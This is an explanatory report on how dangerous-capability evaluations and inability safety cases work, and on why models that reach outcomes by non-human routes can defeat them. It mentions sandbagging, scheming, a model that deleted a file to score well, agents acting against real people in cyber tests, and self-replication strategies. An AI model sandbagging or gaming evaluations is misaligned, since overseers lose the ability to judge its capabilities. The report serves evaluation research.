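# What Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Show When AI Models Take a Different Route from Humans

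## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation meant to tell us?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers mostly test for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, for hacking, and for the ability to carry out AI research without people. They need such tests because a large model's abilities emerge during training, and nobody builds them in one by one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) observes that developers do not know what a system can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

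An early statement of the idea, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), called this kind of testing necessary but not sufficient, partly because testers can look only for threats they have thought of. Since then, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a framework that names capabilities too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the companies use evaluations to decide whether a model has them. Governments have taken up the practice too. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had settled on a voluntary scheme for testing advanced US models.

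Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model could do rather than what it tends to do. In a forum post, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished capabilities evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of what a model tends to do, but its warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" also applies to capability tests.

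### From a threat model to a decision

Testers start from a decision and work back from it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through one example in full, in which an official has to decide whether to allow a model to be deployed. A threat model describes who might cause which harm, by what means and with what help from an AI model. The threat model in this example concerns software developers who work inside critical infrastructure and have no security training.

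Testers next identify the bottleneck, the step or skill they assume would stop most such people. Gekker and colleagues choose the ability to spread from one machine to others while still running malicious code. They rule out programming and scouting the network from outside, because these employees already program and work inside the network. The model crosses their threshold if its code spreads this way and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

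In biology, the assumed bottleneck is often laboratory skill. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and ranges from hand skills to expert judgement. If experts believe that novices fail because they lack it, testers look at whether a model can make up for it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the focus is on bottlenecks because an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment still leaves the user without the necessary centrifuges.

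To choose a bottleneck, testers need a skill decomposition, which divides the task into the separate skills they assume it needs. They usually get it by asking how people do the task.

Testers can rarely run the dangerous task itself, so they use a proxy task, a safe, gradable task that stands in for it. In an example from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers check whether an AI model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the process of building a bioweapon, because it would be unethical to check whether the amateur could build one with the model's help. Even a proxy can go wrong if it is realistic enough. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a pause in the institute's highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of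 them acted against real people.

Before recording a score, testers try to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. This effort, called elicitation, can greatly change the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. After Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Elicitation has no natural stopping point. Testers usually aim to roughly match the effort of a motivated attacker, but how much effort that is remains an open question.

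Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the final step extrapolation. After specifying a risk, building a proxy for it and eliciting the model's performance on that proxy, the developer uses the result to estimate how badly things could go in actual use. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back.

### Question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials

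Question sets are the cheapest format. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Other sets need longer answers, such as the open-ended one on laboratory protocols listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a safety document for a life-sciences model. The addendum also lists a multi-select set on troubleshooting in virology.

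In an agent task, the model has tools and works through many steps by itself. The standard cyber example is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent example from biology. The firm Sequitur Research gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a simulated laboratory workflow on three benign organisms and measured how much of it the model could carry out on its own.

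In expert red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker. A virologist, for example, might pose as a would-be terrorist, question the model at length and judge whether its answers would help. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the format's weakness is that the exercise tends to end once harmful content appears. Red-team reports rarely include what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

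Uplift trials make that comparison. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. That result covers only writing a protocol, and a 153-person trial in a real laboratory found no significant effect on completing a multistage task.

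The formats also differ in how much they depend on the breakdown into skills being correct. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes "bottleneck assessments", which test for particular missing skills, from "threat simulation assessments", which run a large part of the scenario from end to end. A simulation can be run without assuming that a given skill is indispensable, but it is slow and expensive, so developers use simulations sparingly.

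### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

If a model does something in a test, it can do it. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also have prompted it badly or used a poor proxy for the ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on what a model can do but cannot set an upper bound.

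*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) quantifies this asymmetry for searches for rare failures. Suppose a red team's procedure produces a false finding with probability ε. A reproducible finding then multiplies the odds of a real problem by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A search that finds nothing barely changes the odds, however many attempts it included, because one would expect to find nothing whether or not the problem exists.

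Repeated failures are weaker evidence against rare successes than against common ones. If a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of ten, it has about a 0.5% chance of failing fifty times in a row, so fifty failures are evidence that the true rate is lower. If it succeeds in one attempt out of a thousand, it has a 95% chance of failing all fifty, so fifty failures do little to rule out that rate. Both figures hold only for the task as set, with the prompts and tools that the testers used.

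Success on a proxy does not prove danger either. Answering virology questions correctly shows only that a model can answer such questions. In a 2025 call for better tests, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked for ones that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks, so that a strong score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Such a test needs tasks as hard as the hardest step in the threat model, and the model must work out the subtasks and connect them without help. The test also needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Many benchmarks fall short on this point, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

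Ruling out a danger requires evidence that the model can't cause it. An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. It can form the core of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for cyberattacks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect evidence of inability. Testers get direct evidence by having the model attempt the dangerous action or something close to it, and indirect evidence by showing that the model lacks some skill they assume the action requires. Indirect evidence is easier to get, but it is only as reliable as that assumption.

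Many results settle neither question. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The tests had not shown that they would, either.

One response to these problems, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), is to treat every score as a lower bound and leave a generous margin. This is sensible when the model has a bit more of the measured ability than the tests showed, but it helps much less when the model reaches the same result without using that ability at all.

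### Two ways to multiply

Suppose two people can both multiply 47 by 36. One uses the written method from school: 6 times 47 is 282, 30 times 47 is 1,410, and the sum is 1,692. The other has memorised every product up to 99 times 99. They use different routes, where a route is the combination of skills, knowledge and tools that a person or model actually uses to complete a task. The written method is mostly reasoning, which means combining steps to work out an answer the person did not already know. Using the memorised tables is recall, which means producing an answer from facts, patterns or procedures learned earlier (for a model, in training).

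Both methods use recall and reasoning, in different proportions. The written method relies on recall of the ordinary times table. Someone who has memorized the products of two-digit numbers still has to reason when the numbers are larger. To multiply 4,732 by 1,685, they can split each number into pairs of digits, recall four products, shift them into place and add. This takes fewer steps than the written method, which needs sixteen single-digit products.

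An examiner wants to know who can multiply, and tests the skills the written method requires: single-digit products, carrying while multiplying, and addition. The person with the tables has never needed to carry while multiplying and may well fail that part. If so, the examiner will wrongly report that this person cannot multiply.

A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. If an exam offers four possible answers to 47 × 36 and only one ends in 2, anyone who knows that 7 × 6 is 42 can pick it. Gekker and colleagues make the same complaint about WMDP, where guessing, eliminating wrong options and full understanding all earn the same mark. They also cite a model that was asked to output the same content as a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

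Whether recall counts as a shortcut depends on what the tester wants to know. If a software flaw in a test was also in the training data, a model may write the attack from memory. This shows that the model can exploit a known flaw, but not whether it can discover a new one. An attacker who needs only the known flaw could still use the recalled attack, so recall is a shortcut only when the threat model depends on finding new flaws.

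### Finding a way, or doing what people do

Hubinger's post is partly about training a model on a task before testing it, to draw out its full ability. In the discussion below it, a reader brought up the arcade game Q*bert. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can score three million points within eight hours of play. If they train it on the play of human experts, it may fail, because playing as experts do takes many subskills that are hard to learn. If they let it learn by trial and error, with the score as its reward, it may find a bug in the game, as an earlier algorithm did, and reach the total without those subskills. The reply in the thread was that being able to "find a way to do this task" is a separate capability from being able to do it as people do.

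Whether a test should measure human skills or the ability to reach an outcome by any route depends on its purpose. An employer who wants to know whether a model can take over complex human work may not care that it can exploit a bug in Q*bert. A cyberattack or a pathogen does the same damage however it was produced, so the tester needs to know whether the model can produce one by any method. A test that divides the task into the skills humans use mostly measures whether the model can do what humans do.

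There are general reasons to expect AI models to differ from humans in their methods and abilities. Redwood Research notes that models might do better by using "inhuman strategies" than by imitating human demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models train on far more varied material than any person reads, which may give them a different mix of abilities and make it hard to list the threats in advance.

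Two errors can follow. One is false reassurance, which means concluding that a model cannot cause a harm when it can. The examiner who failed the person with the tables made this error. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from biology. Experts may agree that coming up with new threats is a bottleneck, but a model that fails a test of such ideas may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. The other error is false alarm, which means concluding that a model can cause a harm when it cannot. An examiner may be making this error about the same person if he sets only two-digit problems and infers from a perfect score that the person can multiply numbers of any length. False reassurance can lead to a reckless release, while false alarm can lead to needless restrictions. Gekker and colleagues point out that such restrictions deprive people of a model's benefits. They can also erode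 people's trust in evaluations, making it harder to act on one when a risk does emerge.

Changing the pass mark on the carrying test does not eliminate both errors. A higher mark produces more false reassurance and fewer false alarms, and a lower mark does the reverse. Wherever the mark is set, the test does not measure whether someone who uses a different method can multiply.

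## How does a failed test become an argument that a model is safe?

The examiner who reported that someone could not multiply because they could not carry was assuming, without saying so, that multiplying requires carrying. Arguments from AI evaluations also have unstated premises. A developer who argues that a model is safe to release because it failed a hacking test must add claims about which tasks matter, who might use the model, and how well the testers elicited its abilities.

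*Safety case template for frontier AI* spells these claims out for cyberattacks. Arthur Goemans of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote it in 2024 with colleagues there and at the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's companion post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says people already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

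### From a claim about risk to a test score

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Narrower claims support a broad claim at the top, and evidence supports the narrowest claims. Two kinds of inference connect the levels. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. For example, a developer might go through the kinds of cyberattack one at a time to argue that a model poses no cyber risk. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. To show that a model is bad at finding software flaws, a developer might show that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises.

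Both inferences need a side-claim, an extra premise without which the conclusion does not follow. Decomposition needs the list of parts to be complete, and substitution needs the exercises and test conditions to represent the real ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a review method called Assurance 2.0 to this template. In its example, a developer claims that it can take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack, and shows that each of the three stages of its response is quick. Delays between the stages could still make the response take longer than seven days, so the argument also needs the claim that there are no such delays.

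Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques defenders already see and understand, and novel ones, which AI might make possible and resemble no known attack. Developers may not be able to foresee novel attacks well enough to test for them, so the argument about them relies on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

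For conventional attacks, the argument relies on tests. The developer lists risk models, which are threat models that each specify an attacker, a means of attack and a target. In the template's main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that an AI model that cannot enable these attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones.

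The developer then substitutes proxy tasks for the real attack. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on discovering flaws and one on exploiting them, with pass marks that correspond to levels of attacker. Next, the developer replaces the claim about what the model can do on these challenges with a claim about what it scored in a particular setup, such as an automated test in which a human may step in to help. To justify this, the developer needs evidence that the testers brought out the model's best performance and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

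Because the model scored below the apprentice's mark, the argument goes, it cannot raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level at finding or exploiting flaws. It therefore does not enable the easiest attacks and is unlikely to enable harder conventional ones.

Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. The developer may miss a relevant risk model because attack methods are kept secret. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the model can do by combining abilities. A hostile state may have better data for training the model than the evaluators have.

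Barrett and Fox's team distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, and an undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but shows that the claim does not follow from it. The possibility of a model taking another route is an undercutting defeater, because the model may still be able to carry out the attack even if the testers ran every challenge properly and recorded every score correctly.

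### Where the template assumes a route

Testing only the easiest risk models assumes that attacks that are harder for people are also harder for models. The template ranks attackers by human experience and resources, from a novice with no technical training to a well-resourced state. This ranking is fairly dependable among people, because someone who cannot do an apprentice's work can rarely do an expert's. It is less dependable for anyone who works differently. The person with the memorised tables may fail a schoolchild's exercise in carrying and still multiply 4,732 by 1,685. If a model's abilities are similarly uneven, it could fail at the easiest attack but succeed at a harder one.

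The proxy tasks assume a route more directly. According to the template, they are adequate if failing them implies that the risk model is of no concern. Goemans and colleagues suggest two reasons this might hold. The challenges may resemble "the necessary steps in this risk model", or they may strongly predict success at tasks that are "essential for vulnerability discovery". Both reasons require knowing which steps are necessary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, uses looser wording and describes agent tests in which a model attempts activities that "might be necessary" to carry out the threat model. Such activities are sensible to test, but failing at one supports an inability argument only if it is in fact necessary.

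The template's proposed evidence for its proxies comes largely from people. Experts estimate, or experimenters measure, how well each kind of attacker would do on the challenges. This establishes what a score means for a person. An apprentice who solves a given number of challenges usually has the other skills that apprentices have, so the score is a fair guide to what they could do in a real attack. A model with the same score may lack some of those other skills or have skills that no apprentice has.

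Footnote 7 of the template discusses the possibility that a model takes a different route from the one evaluators demonstrate in fine-tuning, a form of elicitation that trains the model further on examples of the task done successfully. The model may be unable to learn the demonstrated method but able to find another successful strategy "that the evaluators did not think of". Fine-tuning on the evaluators' method would then fail to reveal what the model can do.

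This problem, which the footnote describes as one of elicitation, also affects the choice of proxy tasks, where the consequences are worse. A model can still pass the right task by using its own method, even if testers demonstrate the wrong one. But if they test a step that the model would skip in a real attack, better elicitation will not help, because the score measures an ability the model does not need for the attack.

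Monitoring only partly fills the gap. Goemans and colleagues include it because novel attacks are hard to foresee. But a familiar attack that a model carries out in an unfamiliar way still counts as conventional, and for conventional attacks the argument depends on the tests.

### Listing strategies and combining scores

The template builds on a more general account from earlier in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares arguments that an AI system is safe to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail, or might be honest. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant.

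In their version, a red team first lists the strategies that users or the AI system itself could use to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer must show that the system fails even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and that the system will not gain those abilities after release. The developer must also show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and the AI system at finding strategies.

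This version makes it easier to see where evaluators could miss a route. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some ways of causing harm. They also say that failure after fine-tuning is strong evidence only that the system cannot do the task by the strategies in the training examples. In one of their examples, the strategy is for an AI system to earn money on the internet and copy itself until it has substantial resources, and the narrow proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that could not open this account might still earn money another way.

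The AI system might think of a strategy that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue this is unlikely by testing how well the system plans. Such a test would be useful if the system has to work out a new plan, but less useful if it can recall a suitable procedure from its training data or try many small variations until one works.

Testers who have scores for several skills still have to combine them. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe a way to do this in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. The paper is about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but its account of capability tests is general. The testers first draw a graph in which each node is a capability and each arrow shows that one capability depends on or influences another. They choose tasks that measure the capabilities,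 run them, and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task. They then combine these into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability at the top of the graph. Balesni and colleagues note that evaluators usually make these judgements informally, without explicitly drawing the graph or assigning probabilities.

The final probability depends on the graph as well as on the scores. A low score on a skill lowers the probability much more if the skill is necessary than if another skill can replace it. A skill left out of the graph does not affect the probability, however good the model is at it.

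Balesni and colleagues therefore require the graph to contain every relevant capability and the tests to cover every node. Otherwise, poor results on the existing tests must strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. They add that there is no agreed procedure for making sure threat modelling is complete.

They also give the example of a model that can solve hard physics problems either analytically, by deriving an exact answer, or computationally, by writing a simulation that gives a very close approximation. Suppose the model is much better at simulation. If testers try to elicit its full ability by fine-tuning it only on analytic solutions, it will become less likely to try simulation, and its score will understate its ability.

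### The assumptions behind a failed test

*Declare and Justify*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists assumptions that arguments of this kind usually leave unstated. For a model that already exists, these are that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately. They count a proxy task as valid only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the dangerous task in a way nobody anticipated, without being able to do the proxy task, then failure on the proxy could not support a strong safety argument.

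They think evaluators who understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers did could perhaps justify this assumption for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, which may cause harm in "inhuman ways" that do not require competence at the proxy tasks. The two cases are harder to separate when the attacker uses an agent. Someone who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work does not need to know which route it will take, so evaluators could understand the attacker perfectly and still miss the route.

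Arguments about future models need further assumptions. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, easier skills that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, they infer that it also lacks the dangerous capability and that they can safely continue training for a while. This inference holds only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous capability and appears early enough for a scheduled test to detect it. Evaluators also need valid proxy tasks for the precursor, adequate elicitation and accurate forecasts.

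Some orderings are plausible. *Declare and Justify* gives the example that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor. But researchers have no good general way to establish which capabilities come first. In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart describe how the warning could fail. The gap between the two capabilities might be shorter than the interval between tests, or a common cause might produce both at once. A model might also develop the dangerous capability without the expected precursor, for example by reaching the same result through a route that does not use it.

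### When failing a skill rules out a task

Let T be a dangerous task and A a skill. The inference "the model fails A, so it cannot do T" is valid only if every available route to T needs A. If any available route avoids A, a model that fails A may still be able to do T.

The routes available to a model depend on the setting. Trial and error, for example, needs many attempts and some sign of which ones came closer to succeeding. It may not work against a target that locks after one wrong attempt, but it may work if the attacker has a copy of the target on their own computer.

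If everyone who has done T had A, that is evidence only about human routes. The case that every route needs A is stronger if A is part of doing T. For example, anyone who multiplies two numbers on paper has to write down the digits of the answer, whatever method they use.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model can complete T by either of two routes. Route 1 needs recall and reasoning, and route 2 needs recall and trial and error. In a single attempt, the model has a 0.9 chance of getting through the part that needs recall. Its chance is 0.2 for the part that needs reasoning and 0.7 for the part that needs trial and error. Assume that the skills are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The chance of completing each route is then the product of its parts:

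- Route 1: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Route 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Evaluators who know only route 1 will report a 0.18 chance of success. The model's actual chance is 0.63 if it takes route 2. If one success at recall lets it try both ways of finishing, its chance rises to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.68.

Better elicitation along route 1 would not reveal this. If a better prompt doubled the model's reasoning score to 0.4, the evaluators' estimate would rise to 0.36, still far below 0.63.

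The conclusion also holds without assuming that the skills are independent. The chance of completing route 1 is at most 0.2, because the model completes the reasoning part only 20% of the time. The chance of completing route 2 is at least 0.6, because recall fails at most 10% of the time and trial and error at most 30%, so the route fails at most 40% of the time.

A larger number of failed tests does not solve the problem either. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the example of a published 2024 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. They calculate how many attempts, each being one try at one milestone, an agent could make in real use before the evidence no longer supported, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that its chance of completing the task was at most 1%. The limit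 is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

Both figures depend on stated conditions, including that the agent skips no milestone and that "no alternative route exists". The tests do not check these conditions. Even ten thousand failures at the second milestone would not show whether an agent could complete the task without passing that milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues caution that the four milestones may not be the only route. They also cite Højmark and colleagues' finding that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

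One way to challenge a claim that a skill is necessary for an outcome is to look for cases where the outcome occurred without it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a published argument about severe harm. They found past incidents that caused such harm without one of the skills the argument treats as necessary.

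### What the templates can still support

Even with these problems, stating the argument is better than leaving it unstated, because a written template gives critics something specific to dispute. Someone who suspects that a model has another route can challenge the side-claim that the proxy tasks are adequate, and the developer then has to answer the objection. AISI reports that drafting the template brought out many concrete disagreements in this way. Goemans and colleagues do not say that their template guarantees safety, and they describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of this kind.

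Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to write down, publish and justify their assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Goemans and colleagues think that even an imperfect safety case can make a decision more rigorous. The two groups disagree about what a developer may do when nobody can show that the tested skills are necessary.

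A second defence of the templates is that developers can set conservative thresholds, so that a model triggers safeguards well before it reaches a dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues propose this to protect against elicitation methods that the evaluators do not know about. The margin helps less when the model has another route. In the invented example, suppose a developer considers a 0.5 chance of completing T unacceptable and cautiously sets the threshold at 0.25. The model scores 0.18 and passes, although its real chance is at least 0.63. To set the threshold low enough, the developer would need some idea of how much better the other route is.

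A low threshold also doesn't make it more certain that the skill is necessary. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues analyzed a fragment of the cyber template that had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Under the same rule, a developer who is only 80% confident that every route needs the tested skill can't get more than 80% confidence from the argument, however strong its other parts are. Barrett and colleagues note that a different structure might give more confidence, such as one with several independent arguments for the same claim.

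An inability argument is strongest when a model fails every test by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For such a model, the argument requires only that every route to catastrophe need at least one of the skills the model lacks, and that skill can differ from route to route.

The two-route example shows why this condition is much weaker. Suppose the model scored 0.02 on reasoning and 0.03 on trial and error. Even with perfect recall, its chance of completing T by either route could not exceed 0.05, whether or not the skills were independent. A third route could not rely on either skill, and the more skills the model scores very low on, the fewer such routes there can be.

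Clymer and colleagues use the term "margin of safety" for the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. They suggest measuring it with component tasks or with easier versions of the whole task. Easier versions are better evidence if testers grade only the outcome, because the model can then use any route. A margin measured on component tasks shows how far the model is from completing the route the testers had in mind.

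The argument is only strong if the model fails the tests by a wide margin. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component task could plausibly make up the difference by learning from material supplied while it works. AISI similarly considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but holds that confidence in it should decrease as scores approach the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as AI improved, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too.

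AISI's advice to lose confidence as scores approach the thresholds works if developers apply it to all of a model's abilities. If they apply it only to the skills that people need, an uneven model can stay far below every threshold while its other abilities improve. The model in the invented example scored only 0.2 for reasoning, but it already scored 0.9 for recall, so it was not failing everything.

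## How do we know that models reach answers by other routes than people?

The model with two routes was a hypothetical example, but researchers have found real models that do familiar tasks in unfamiliar ways. They either trace how a model produces an answer internally or change the task and see whether the model still succeeds. Tracing gives more direct evidence, but so far it works best on short, simple problems. Researchers can change almost any task, but the results are easier to misread.

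### How language models add

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what the company's researchers saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. In parallel, another part worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The model did this instead of recalling a memorised answer or using the written method from school, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the 1.

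The model partly relied on recall, since it had stored the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, much as people do. But it never carried the 1. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Testers who relied on the model's explanation would have concluded that it adds as people do.

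In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four models whose inner workings anyone can inspect, using a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on one sum, replaced a small piece of its internal state with the same piece from a different sum, and measured how much the answer shifted. A large shift means that the piece matters to the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the pieces that mattered most accounted for 96% of the model's performance by the team's measure. The model needed only about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5%, in each of its middle and later layers.

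Most of these neurons behaved like crude rules of thumb. One responds to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, this neuron and several others, each responding to a different pattern, raise the probability of 158, and their small contributions add up. The team call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor look up memorised answers.

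Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In the three models they studied, the internal codes for numbers lie along a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring reflects its size, while its position around the coil repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers and so reflects properties such as its last digit and whether it is odd. The model adds two numbers by rotating one position by the other, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours from nine brings it to two.

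The researchers also tested this by patching. They fitted a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, to the model's internal state for a number, then replaced the original state with the fitted version. In GPT-J, the fitted version was about 86% as effective as the original at restoring the right answer. Removing the helix from the internal state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. The fit was poorer for some other tasks, including one that multiplied numbers by 1.5, so the models may use additional structure for those tasks.

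Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they disagree about how these models add. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that repeating patterns of this kind are only part of a more complex mechanism. Neither account includes carrying, so testing these models on carrying would test something they apparently don't use.

This research on how some older models add small numbers undermines the assumption that a model must follow human steps to reach the answers humans reach, but it doesn't show how a current model would plan a cyberattack. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

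### Recall and reasoning in the same answer

The same kind of research suggests that recall and reasoning are hard to separate even inside a model. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found that it first produced an internal representation of Texas and then connected it to Austin. When they replaced that representation with one of California, Claude answered Sacramento. A model could have stored the answer to the whole question, but Claude was recalling two facts and combining them, which is a small piece of reasoning that depends entirely on recall.

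Dependence can also run the other way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on four-digit sums and deliberately gave wrong answers to 5% of them. The models could reproduce those wrong answers only by memorising them. They did so almost perfectly and still got new sums right.

Even when the model had memorised a wrong answer to an addition problem, it worked towards the right answer and then overwrote it. Just before the last layer, the researchers could read off the first digit of the correct sum about half the time, and the first digit of the memorised answer only about a tenth of the time. By the end of the last layer, the wrong digit had almost always replaced the right one.

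In a second task, the models answered questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. Again, some of the answers in the training data were wrong. When the researchers erased the models' internal representation of the mentor, the models became worse at giving even the memorised wrong answers, which didn't require identifying the mentor. In these models, recall had developed from the mechanisms for reasoning. The models are tiny and their tasks artificial, so larger models may work differently. But the result suggests that recall and reasoning may not be separate parts, so a tester may not be able to measure one while ignoring the other.

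### Chess without explicit search

Strong human chess players and conventional chess programs both calculate ahead: if I move here, she moves there, and then I can take the rook. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe a network that plays very well without being programmed to calculate ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does calculate ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained the network to predict these estimates from the position and the move alone.

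The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. In effect, the network had learned to approximate the results of searches that Stockfish had done in advance.

An examiner who thought that grandmaster-level chess required explicit search would have wrongly concluded that this network could not play at that level. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorising positions cannot explain its play either. Only 14.7% of the positions in an ordinary test set were also in the training data, and most of those were from openings. The overlap was only 1.33% for the puzzle positions. The network has learned something more general than individual positions, such as a pattern that many positions share.

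A network that runs no explicit search may still look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, with the program's usual search switched off. The study used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version does not, since these are the most likely to need calculation.

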